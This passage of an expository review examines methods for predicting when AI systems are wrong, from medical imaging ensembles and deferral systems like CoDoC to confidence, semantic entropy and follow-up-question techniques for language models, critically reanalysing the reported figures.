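The property that prevents the problem is alignment. The program's confidence b is aligned with the person's confidence h if the true chance of a bleed never falls when either one rises and the other doesn't fall. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

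max [ P(bleed | h, b) − P(bleed | h′, b′) ], over all pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

In the table it is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. If there are no violations, some monotone rule is optimal. If the violations are small, the best monotone rule is close to optimal.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the program separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. The display would then show 70% or 40% to a doctor who suspects a bleed, and 10% or 80% to one who doesn't. Treating whenever the display is above 50% would be the right rule for all 300 patients. The drawback is that the doctor has to record a judgement before seeing the program's figure, and the hospital needs labelled cases at every level of confidence.

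The evidence that alignment matters in practice is suggestive but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first analysed existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and incomes with an AI's advice. People shifted towards the AI's confidence whatever their own had been, which supports the assumption that they follow monotone rules. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But this compares just four tasks that differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution.

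Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, saw a calibrated AI's probability that it was red, and could revise their guess. The researchers varied alignment by skewing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups also saw different cards, so alignment wasn't the only difference between them.

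A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because its players saw the same kinds of cards as the worst-aligned group but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures to players' confidence. Recalibration reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong among players who had started with the best guess and weak among the others. Recalibration is the version a hospital could use, so 2 points is the more relevant figure, though a finer recalibration might achieve more.

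Alignment may also affect how quickly people learn when to trust a system. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure learning by regret, the total benefit a person loses over T decisions compared with someone who used the best rule from the start. In general, the person has to learn what to do for each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With |H| levels of human confidence and |B| levels of AI confidence, the worst-case regret of any learner grows at least in proportion to √(|H|·|B|·T). Under perfect alignment, the person needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and a simple learning procedure keeps regret to the order of √(|H|·T·log T). With three levels of human confidence and 100 of AI confidence, the person learns three cut-offs instead of 300 separate answers. The result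 assumes that the person learns the correct answer after every case. A radiologist often doesn't, particularly when a missed bleed causes no symptoms or the patient goes to another hospital.

All of this assumes that the person's confidence is fixed, but it may not be. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. Some people's confidence became more accurate as a result. Others became overconfident, took the AI's correct advice less often and made more mistakes. If the shift carries over to the judgements doctors record before they see the program's figure, a hospital that has calibrated its display to those judgements will have to keep recalibrating it.

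## Tests on stored cases: predicting the errors of classifiers and vision systems

An outsider can build an error predictor by training a second model on the primary model's past mistakes, by measuring how unusual a case is, or by comparing the primary model's output with those of other models. Researchers mostly test these methods on stored cases with known answers, which lets them check thousands of predictions without putting anyone at risk.

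### Training a second model on past mistakes

Researchers run the primary model on cases with known answers and label each input "right" or "wrong" depending on whether the model's output matches the answer. They then train a second model to predict that label from the input. For a new case, the second model estimates the chance of error before anyone knows the correct answer.

Roboticists took up this method early, partly because a robot can often collect the right answers itself. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues used it on a small drone flying through dense forest (*Introspective Perception*, 2016). The drone estimated the distance to the trees from single-camera images and used those estimates to choose among 78 possible five-metre flight paths. On flights to collect data, the researchers added a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably. For each image, they used the stereo measurements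 to calculate the fraction of paths that the single-camera system had correctly classified as clear or blocked, then trained the predictor on those fractions.

The predictor received the current image and the motion between recent images, but not the depth estimate, so it could only learn which scenes tend to cause errors. It still predicted errors better than the depth system's own uncertainty estimate did. When Daftry and colleagues discarded the images with the worst predictor scores, the average depth error in the remaining images fell further than when they discarded those with the highest uncertainty. With a less accurate depth system, the system's own uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance.

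Daftry and colleagues also tried the predictor in flight. Whenever its score passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and shifted position without turning, for about three seconds, to get a better view. The alarms coincided with overexposed images, fast rotations and open ground that the training images had not included. With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene, further than it flew without the predictor. The flight test is better evidence than a test on stored images, but the drone responded automatically, so nobody had to interpret the warning.

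Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict the failures of self-driving cars. They used three months of data from BMW's research vehicles and counted each disengagement of the self-driving system as a failure. The network receives a sequence of data about the car's state and the number of objects the car has detected, and learns which sequences come before a disengagement. It predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 80%. The group's follow-up, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), added camera images and raised the accuracy to above 85%, with a false positive rate of 20%.

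At that false positive rate, a predictor that assessed each ten-second stretch of driving separately would give about 72 false warnings in an hour without any trouble, which drivers would find hard to tolerate. The accuracy figure also comes from unusually eventful data. The follow-up used 14 hours of driving. In *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the Technical University of Munich reports around 2,500 driver interventions. If both figures describe the same recordings, there was an intervention every 20 seconds on average. The university also acknowledges that the system can predict only the kinds of situation it has already seen.

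Serious failures are usually too rare to learn from directly. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that uses two networks to address this. The first learns where in an image the robot's depth estimates are likely to be wrong, using plentiful examples from a depth camera. A much smaller number of failures is then used to train the second network to predict which of these errors will stop the robot. The robot uses the predictions to choose its route, and in the experiments this reduced navigation failures by more than 80% compared with planners that learned only from where the robot had failed before. A hospital has a similar problem, since it may have thousands of scans but few confirmed misses.

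### Risk Advisor

The drone and car predictors were each built for one kind of machine. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) presents Risk Advisor, an error predictor that works with any classifier. It consists of ten models, each made of decision trees. The models differ because each trains on different random samples of the classifier's training data, labeled to show which cases the classifier got wrong.

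For a new case, model i gives a chance of error pᵢ, and P is the average of the ten. Risk Advisor measures uncertainty with the entropy H, which is 0 when a probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%:

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

It then splits H(P) into two parts:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the ten values H(pᵢ). It is high when similar cases have different answers, so that more data of the same kind wouldn't help.
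- Epistemic uncertainty is the remainder, H(P) minus that average. It is high when the ten models disagree, which tends to happen where training cases are scarce.

If all ten models give a 50% chance of error, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If five give 0% and five give 100%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Lahoti and colleagues suggest handing the first case to a person and collecting more training data for the second. They interpret a high P as a sign that the classifier is too simple for the task and needs replacing. A hospital with a closed product can only hand cases to a person, though it could pass the other two suggestions on to the vendor.

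The overall risk score, P + H(P), depends only on P, although Lahoti and colleagues present it as a combination of all the sources of uncertainty. Up to P = 2/3 the score rises with P, so it ranks cases exactly as P alone would. Above that it falls, and an output that is certain to be wrong gets the same score as one with a 23% chance of error. This drop probably matters little for a good classifier, which gives few outputs that are more likely wrong than right. But because the score uses only P, the breakdown of uncertainty helps to choose a remedy and does almost nothing to find errors.

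Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on nine datasets. It outperformed the classifiers' own confidence scores by the most on tabular data. For a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that predicted people's incomes from census records, Risk Advisor predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the forest's own uncertainty. The gains were much smaller for images. The AUROC was 0.80 compared with 0.78 for a network that classified small photographs, and there was no difference for handwritten digits. Risk Advisor uses decision trees, which are poorly suited to raw images, so a neural network might have done better.

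In a test that resembles a hospital's situation, the researchers trained classifiers to detect heart disease in US patients and tested them on a mix that included patients from Britain, Switzerland and Hungary. Risk Advisor predicted errors better than the classifier's own confidence for three of the four classifiers, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.79, and slightly worse for the random forest. Epistemic uncertainty did not reliably identify people from populations missing from the training data. Its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.74 on the heart data, and between 0.48 and 0.57 on census data where the training set left out women.

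Risk Advisor needs the classifier's training data, which vendors of medical software rarely share. A hospital could train a similar predictor on its own labelled cases instead, if it had enough of them.

### Unusual cases and a second opinion from statistics

Another approach is to distrust outputs for cases that don't resemble the ones a model handles well. The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares a new case with the training cases in each class. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. A low score means that the case looks more like another class than the predicted one. Risk Advisor beat the trust score in nearly every comparison.

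Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, wanted a measure that doctors could use without the original training data. They worked mainly with the GRACE score, which estimates a patient's chance of dying within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. Their method compares GRACE's estimate with one from a cruder model:

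1. Take the averages and correlations of the patients' characteristics, separately for those who died and those who survived. The researchers used 13,777 patients, of whom 7.5% had died.
2. Generate at least a million imaginary patients from each summary and calculate the GRACE risk of each.
3. For a real patient with a GRACE risk of r, calculate how much more common r is among the imaginary deaths than among the imaginary survivors. Call this ratio β.
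4. Combine β with the overall death rate π to get an alternative estimate, πβ / (πβ + 1 − π). The unreliability score is the gap between this estimate and r.

Suppose GRACE gives a patient a 30% risk, and that figure is twice as common among the imaginary deaths. The alternative estimate is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.925), or 14%, so the unreliability score is 0.16. Myers and colleagues advise caution above 0.11, the cutoff for the most unreliable 1% of predictions.

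They tested the method on samples from another 29,286 patients. GRACE's predictions were less accurate for the 1% rated most unreliable, and according to *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a summary of the study, they ranked those patients hardly better than random guessing. The trust score was much less useful. GRACE performed about as well on the patients with the lowest trust scores as on everyone else, and a stroke model ranked patients more accurately in the low-score group than in the rest.

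One reason to be cautious about this result is that the formula always gives patients with the same GRACE risk the same unreliability score, however different they are in other ways. The method therefore identifies ranges of GRACE risk where the figure is suspect, rather than unusual patients. If a group contains only patients with similar GRACE risks, GRACE will rank them poorly even if it works equally well for everyone, so some of the apparent failure may come from how the group was selected.

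Myers and colleagues also warn that a low unreliability score doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. If a patient's recorded characteristics reveal little about their risk, the two estimates can agree and still be wrong.

Stanford researchers looked for unusual scans to find bleeds that a commercial program had missed, as Carey describes in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*. They trained a model on Stanford's own scans and radiology reports, and used it to convert each scan into a list of numbers. They then measured how far each scan was from those where the program had correctly returned "no". The program had missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. Treating the more distant scans as suspicious raised sensitivity to 75%, or to 81% with a stricter cut-off, but moderately increased false positives. The method works here because the program's correct "no"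 results are all scans without bleeds, so being unlike them is a sign of a bleed.

### Five more models read the scan

Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) compares the commercial tool's output with the outputs of five neural networks, or sub-models, of different designs. Fang and colleagues trained the sub-models to detect brain haemorrhages, using 18,370 head scans from a public 2019 competition. Each sub-model receives the same scan as the commercial tool and returns yes or no. The level of agreement is the share of the five that return the same answer as the tool.

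The researchers then chose cut-offs that turn the agreement into one of three labels for the radiologist.

| Tool's output | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100% agreement | 60% or 80% | 0%, 20% or 40% |
| "No" | 100% agreement | 20% to 80% | 0% |

A "no" gets a warning only if all five sub-models return "yes". The cut-offs reflect radiologists' advice and the tool's accuracy at each level of agreement. The researchers probably measured that accuracy on the test scans, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

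Fang and colleagues released a preprint in May 2025 and published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. The preprint gives the detailed counts, and Carey's article *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports matching main results from the published version. The test used 2,919 head scans, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage. The main primary model was an unnamed FDA-cleared tool that gives a yes-or-no answer and marks suspicious slices.

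| Tool's output and the sub-models' answers | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", all five agree | 632 | 21 |
| "Yes", at least one disagrees | 151 | 39 |
| "No", all five agree | 847 | 117 |
| "No", at least one disagrees | 697 | 415 |

By these counts, the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, a sensitivity of about 60%, well below Aidoc's 84% in Geneva. A "no" was wrong 12% of the time when all five sub-models agreed with it, compared with 37% when at least one disagreed. Both error rates are high partly because 45% of the test patients had a bleed, far more than in most clinics.

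Agreement mostly reflects how obvious a scan is. In 281 scans that the researchers examined more closely, blood volume best predicted full agreement on a "yes". Disagreement was more common for faint bleeds, and for calcium deposits and tumours that look like blood.

### Errors that all the models share

The tool made 592 errors, and in 138 of them (23%) all five sub-models agreed with it. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these as a small minority, 4% of cases. They are just under 5% of all scans, but most scans contain no error to detect.

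The ensemble did worse on missed bleeds than these totals suggest. The accuracy gains that Fang and colleagues report imply that it gave about 100 of the tool's 532 missed bleeds the "decreased confidence" label. It labeled another 117 "increased confidence", so more missed bleeds came with reassurance than with a warning. The other 300 or so got neither label.

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members don't all make it. If each of the five sub-models independently missed half of the 532 bleeds that the tool missed, all five would miss 1 in 32 of them, or about 17. The actual number was 117, because the errors aren't independent. Very faint bleeds and bleeds that look like something harmless are hard for every network. The sub-models also learned from the same competition scans, so a type of bleed that is rare or mislabelled in those scans could mislead all of them. Fang and colleagues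 don't know whether the commercial tool's developer used those scans too.

Adding more models of the same kind helps only up to a point. The ensemble detected errors better as it grew from one sub-model to four, but the fifth brought little or no gain on one of the two measures. More training data also had diminishing returns. Carey reports that in the published version, performance was nearly at its best with a quarter of the scans (4,592). To catch errors that the sub-models share, a hospital would need a source of evidence that fails in different ways, such as the patient's history or a later scan. Fang and colleagues suggest training the sub-models on artificial examples of difficult bleeds, which might help with the kinds of error people have anticipated.

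In its later policy brief, Stanford HAI reports that the ensemble's performance also differed by patients' gender, age and race. Stanford HAI suggests that the training data contained too few patients from some groups or differed from the test population.

### When a warning costs more than it gains

Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a haemorrhage. They assumed that a radiologist would review every output labelled "decreased confidence" and always find the right answer. They then compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms.

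These two percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The reported numbers are consistent only if the gain is relative to the tool's accuracy among its "yes" (or "no") outputs, while false alarms are a share of all scans. The table therefore also gives both as approximate counts per 1,000 scans.

| | 30% have a bleed | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool returns "yes"** | | | |
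| Relative gain in accuracy | 4.7% | 11% | 38% |
| False alarms | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| Errors corrected per 1,000 scans | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| False alarms per 1,000 scans | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tool returns "no"** | | | |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.41% |
| False alarms | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Errors corrected per 1,000 scans | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| False alarms per 1,000 scans | 11 | 13 | 14 |

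The 38% gain looks large because the tool does so badly when only 5% of patients have a bleed. At that rate, it returns "yes" for about 65 of 1,000 scans, and more than half of those answers are wrong. Correcting 11 of the errors raises the accuracy of a "yes" from 46% to 63%. When 30% of patients have a bleed, the same kind of warning corrects about one error for every false alarm it raises, although the percentages make it look five times better.

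For a "no", by contrast, false alarms make up a larger share of the ensemble's flags as bleeds become rarer, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases. Missed bleeds fall from about 121 per 1,000 scans to 20, and the ensemble flags roughly a fifth of them in each setting, while the number of false alarms hardly changes.

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings on a "no" give a net benefit only at 30%. This treats a false alarm and a missed bleed as equally bad, which few radiologists would accept. At 5%, radiologists would have to reread 18 scans to find 4 bleeds the tool had missed, and many would consider that worthwhile. A more sensitive cut-off would be much harder to defend. If every disagreement triggered a warning, the ensemble would flag about 16 of the 20 missed bleeds, but also about 410 scans where the "no" was right.

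It is also unclear which departments these settings represent. Stanford Medicine describes a net gain at a haemorrhage rate of 30%, which it treats as typical of emergency departments. But when Stanford checked 8,935 of its own scans in 2024, it found haemorrhages in 34.8% of inpatients and only 6.5% of emergency patients. By those figures, warnings on a "no" would help most on the wards, and the emergency department would be close to the least favourable setting. The rate in Geneva's emergency scans was about 15%, so a hospital would need to measure its own rate before choosing a cut-off.

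### CoDoC learns when to defer

The ensemble doesn't show whether the radiologist will do better than the tool on a flagged scan. Google DeepMind's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is meant to estimate this from past decisions. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs three facts about each stored case: the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. It doesn't need the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough.

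From these, CoDoC estimates how accurate the model and the clinicians are at each level of the score. If the model was right in 60% of past cases with scores near 0.5 and clinicians in 85%, CoDoC would hand new cases with such scores to a clinician. If the model was right in 99.5% of cases with scores near 0.02 and clinicians in 98%, CoDoC would accept the model's answer there. The resulting rule typically uses the model for very low and very high scores and a clinician for those in between. CoDoC can't do this for a tool that returns only yes or no.

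The researchers tested CoDoC for breast screening on stored mammograms from the UK, where two radiologists read each mammogram and another step settles disagreements. In the simulation, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this system and missed no more cancers, while clinicians read about a third as many cases. The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5–15% without missing more cases with three of the programs, but not with the other two.

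All of this was a retrospective simulation. When CoDoC "deferred" a case, the researchers looked up the decision a clinician had made years earlier as part of an ordinary workload. A clinician working with CoDoC would see mostly difficult cases and would know that the system had deferred them, and either factor could change how the clinician reads them. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical and note that developers would still have to learn how clinicians interact with such a system.

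Later work has mostly refined the choice between person and machine. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option, in which the person decides with the AI's advice on screen. Because advice can also make people's decisions worse, the system learns from stored readings when to show it and when to hide it. This addresses a weakness of CoDoC, which can only hand a case over completely. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes another system, which passes uncertain cases to a clinician with a short text giving the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. According to the survey, the main obstacles to wider use are hospitals' established routines and clinicians' lack of time for complicated exchanges with software.

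*Answer or Defer?* (2026) points out that researchers fit deferral rules to data resembling the place of use, and that the rules' decisions shift when the share of patients with the disease changes. Suppose a score corresponds to a 50% chance of disease in a clinic where 30% of patients have it. In a clinic where 5% have it, the same score would correspond to a chance of about 11%. A rule fitted at the first clinic would still treat these patients as having a 50% chance.

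### From stored scans to working radiologists

Resampling changes how common a disease is in the data, but it doesn't add new kinds of patients. To simulate a clinic where 5% of patients have a bleed, Fang and colleagues reused the same bleeds and changed only how often they appeared. Real outpatients may have more of the old, faint bleeds that software tends to miss. The labels can also be wrong. A driver may take over from a car that would have coped, and the predictor then learns to count a success as a failure. If the final radiology report is treated as the truth, a bleed that both the radiologist and the tool missed is counted as a correct "no".

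The larger gap is that no radiologist saw the warnings. The table's count of 23 corrected errors is right only if every flagged bleed would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But radiologists read the scans themselves, and Geneva's residents found 47 of the 53 bleeds that their program missed. If Stanford's radiologists did equally well, they would find about 20 of the 23 without the warnings, which could then help them find at most 3 more.

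In the same 1,000 scans, about 27 missed bleeds would be labeled "increased confidence". The radiologists would normally find about 24 of these. If the label led them to overlook one in ten of those 24, that would cancel most or all of the gain from the warnings. Measuring either effect requires an experiment in which physicians see a multi-model warning before deciding.

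## Tests on stored cases: predicting when a language model is wrong

A doctor who asks a language model for the most likely diagnosis gets text, usually without a score. In that case, error predictors that need a score, such as CoDoC, cannot be used. Labelled cases are also harder to collect, because someone has to judge whether each free-text answer is correct. But users can ask a language model about its own answer, and they can ask it the same question many times.

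### Asking for a percentage

The easiest error predictor to obtain is stated confidence, where the user asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested this in *Jev in Medicine*, using medical questions and a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. For each multiple-choice question, the model had to choose an option and give a probability for every option. The table shows its results with a medium amount of reasoning.

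| | Exam questions (MetaMedQA) | Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | Difficult diagnoses (DiagnosisArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,373 | 500 | 915 |
| Answers that were right | 82.7% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| Average stated probability | 97.3% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| AUROC for predicting errors | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Answers with at least 90% stated | 93.2% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Share of those that were right | 85.9% | 86.0% | 91.1% |

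These AUROCs are about as good as those of Risk Advisor on heart-disease classifiers, and obtaining them requires no training. But the percentages are misleading if read literally. On the exam questions, the model gave a probability of at least 90% for 180 of its 237 wrong answers. A doctor who double-checked only the answers below 90% would check 93 answers, find 57 errors and miss the other 180.

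The ranking of answers by confidence is more useful than the percentages. Among the most confident 53% of exam answers, 94.2% were right. So the difference between, say, 96% and 99% is informative, even though both sound nearly certain. To use the ranking, a hospital would have to find a suitable cut-off on its own labelled cases, and its staff would have to check the answers below it, which were 47% of the exam answers here.

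The exam set also makes the model look worse than an ordinary exam would. It includes 162 questions for which the correct option is "I don't know or cannot answer", 100 of them about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that option only 8.6% of the time, so these questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors and must account for at least half of the 180 confident ones. On questions with a real answer, the model was right 94.6% of the time. But doctors sometimes ask questions that the available information can't settle, and the model's stated confidence seems to give little warning of them. The prompt may matter a great deal. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier work in which an older model, GPT-4o, recognised 3.7% of such questions with a plain prompt and 44–52% with prompts that warned of them.

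### What a stated 98% is worth

Some developers now train models specifically to give accurate probabilities. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, reads a case and returns a probability for each option the user has defined, without writing any text. On the exam questions, it was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 compared with 0.146. Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90% in only 48 of its 346 errors.

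This didn't let a user accept more answers, because Jev was also less accurate. The most confident half of its answers was right 93.9% of the time, about the same as for GPT-6 Sol. On the difficult diagnoses its AUROC was 0.645, and no cut-off could compensate for that. About one in four was wrong even among the sixth of its answers with the highest probabilities.

Jev's accuracy at a given probability also varied with the type of question. When Jev gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 93% of the time on exam questions, 88% on research abstracts and 76% on difficult diagnoses. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models of this kind on another set of questions, where Jev was right 98% of the time at that level. A competitor, Solar Decide, gave almost the same average probability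 for its most confident answers (97.9%, compared with Jev's 98.2%), but only 89% of them were right. Across the 13 models, the AUROC for predicting errors ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. A hospital therefore can't assume that a calibration result for one model or kind of question applies to another.

### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated sampling predicts errors from how much a model's answers vary, rather than from its stated confidence. This variation is hard to measure in free text, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing.

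Suppose a doctor asks a model ten times which drug reverses heparin, a blood thinner. Seven answers name protamine, the right drug, two name vitamin K, and one names idarucizumab. All ten are worded differently, so a program that compares the wording counts ten different answers and reports the greatest possible disagreement.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before measuring the spread. Typically, another language model compares answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the score is the entropy of the groups' shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

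H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, and the score is 1.16. The table compares this with other possible results.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Share of the commonest answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 protamine | 100% | 0 |
| 5 protamine, 5 vitamin K | 50% | 1.00 |
| 7 protamine, 2 vitamin K, 1 idarucizumab | 70% | 1.16 |
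| 10 different drugs | 10% | 3.32 |
| 10 vitamin K | 100% | 0 |

The second and third rows show that entropy and a simple vote count can rank cases differently. Seven votes out of ten look more reassuring than five, but the row with seven has higher entropy because it has more rival answers. To convert either score into a probability of error, a hospital needs labelled cases that show how often answers with that score were wrong.

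The last row shows the more serious problem. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the score is zero. Chauhan classifies these stable errors as ones that repeated sampling can't expose. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the fault is in the answer, not the phrasing.

### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, use the model's replies to many questions about its answer without taking any of those replies at face value. Their method works as follows:

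1. The model answers the original question.
2. A program then puts about 50 yes-or-no questions to the model, each one following the original question and answer. The researchers wrote some themselves, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and had GPT-4 write 40 more.
3. For each follow-up question j, the program records zⱼ, the probability that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no".
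4. The program adds the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, it also adds the probability of each option.
5. A linear classifier, trained on questions with known answers, gives each of these numbers a weight and converts the weighted sum into a chance that the answer is right.

Leaving out the extra numbers from step 4, the classifier has the form:

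P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

The classifier learns the weights w from the labelled questions. Suppose that when a model is asked whether it can explain its answer, it gives "yes" a probability of 97% after right answers and 91% after wrong ones. The reply is nearly always "yes", so taking it literally doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier can still use the six-point difference, and it can combine many weak signals like this one.

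If the interface hides the probabilities, the program can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "yes" replies instead. With 20 repetitions, the estimate of a true probability of 50% is typically off by 11 percentage points. Sam and colleagues prove that the resulting weights still converge on the best ones as k and the number of training questions n both grow. The error is of the order of 1/√n + √n/k, so k has to grow faster than √n. In their test with GPT-3.5, sampling lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. But with 50 questions and 20 repetitions, the program needs 1,000 short replies for every answer the doctor wants checked.

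The table gives the AUROCs for two OpenAI models on school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), programming (CodeContests), factual questions (Natural Questions) and reading comprehension (SQuAD).

| | One question about confidence | Repeated sampling | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
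| Programming, GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Facts, GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Facts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reading, GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Reading, GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The follow-up questions helped most in predicting GPT-4o-mini's errors in mathematics and programming, where the other methods did little better than chance. On factual questions, semantic entropy was slightly better for both models. The follow-up questions' AUROCs on factual questions were much higher for three LLaMA 3 models, at about 0.95 each. For one of these models, asking 50 follow-up questions took 0.89 seconds per answer, compared with 2.44 for semantic entropy.

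In this comparison, the follow-up method has the advantage of learning from labelled answers, while repeated sampling and semantic entropy can rank answers without any. The labels help a hospital more if they come from questions similar to those its doctors ask. For the largest LLaMA model, a classifier trained and tested on reading questions had an AUROC of 0.89. When Sam and colleagues trained it on factual questions instead, its AUROC on reading questions fell to 0.79. A single question about confidence had an AUROC of 0.78, so the other follow-up questions added almost nothing when the classifier was trained on factual questions.

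The method also raised false alarms even where its AUROC was good. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on yes-or-no reading questions, its AUROC was 0.84, but only 45% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

All these models are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and current models solve nearly all the school problems in GSM8K. The experiments therefore show that replies to follow-up questions can help predict errors, but not how much they would help with a model like GPT-6 Sol, whose remaining mistakes are different and probably harder to spot.

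The only explanation the method offers is its estimate. A doctor can't learn from the weights what is wrong with an answer, and Sam and colleagues warn against interpreting them that way. When they replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, the model's responses still helped to predict errors, though generally less well.

But the same replies can reveal a change in the model. They distinguished GPT-4o-mini from three other models almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. A vendor can replace the model behind an interface without telling its customers, and an error predictor trained on the old model's mistakes may be wrong about the new one. A hospital could regularly test for such a change to find out when its error predictor needs new labelled cases.

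### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

The follow-up method questions the model that gave the answer. A hospital could ask a different model the same questions, but this would be a mistake if the first model had introspection, also called privileged access, about its own correctness. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes to test for this by comparing the model with another that sees the same text.

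Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied this kind of test to errors. They took two large models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and recorded which questions each got right on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They then trained each model to predict both its own results and the other's. If models had privileged access, each should have been better at predicting its own results.

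When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at predicting both models. This probably reflects its greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama 78.3%. To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues had the predictors judge from the question alone. Llama then predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

These two numbers are fairly weak evidence because Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so a rule that always predicted "right" would have been about as accurate as either predictor. If neither predictor can do better than that rule, comparing their accuracy shows little about which has better information. The case against privileged access rests more on the full set of results, including those with visible answers and those from further tests with other models and without training. Xiao and colleagues report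 that these further tests came out much the same.

### Learning from many models' mistakes

If a model has no special insight into its own errors, an error predictor can also learn from the errors of other models. Xiao and colleagues call error predictors "correctness models". They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on questions, answers, the name of the model that gave each answer, and whether the answer was right. One version learned from about 10,000 answers by a single model. The generalized version learned from answers by eight models, with the same amount of data and training as eight separate predictors would get.

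The table compares methods for predicting the errors that two of the eight models make on MMLU. In the first three rows, an outside model directly outputs a probability that the answer is right.

| Error predictor | AUROC, Llama3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma3-27B | Calibration error, Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.166 |
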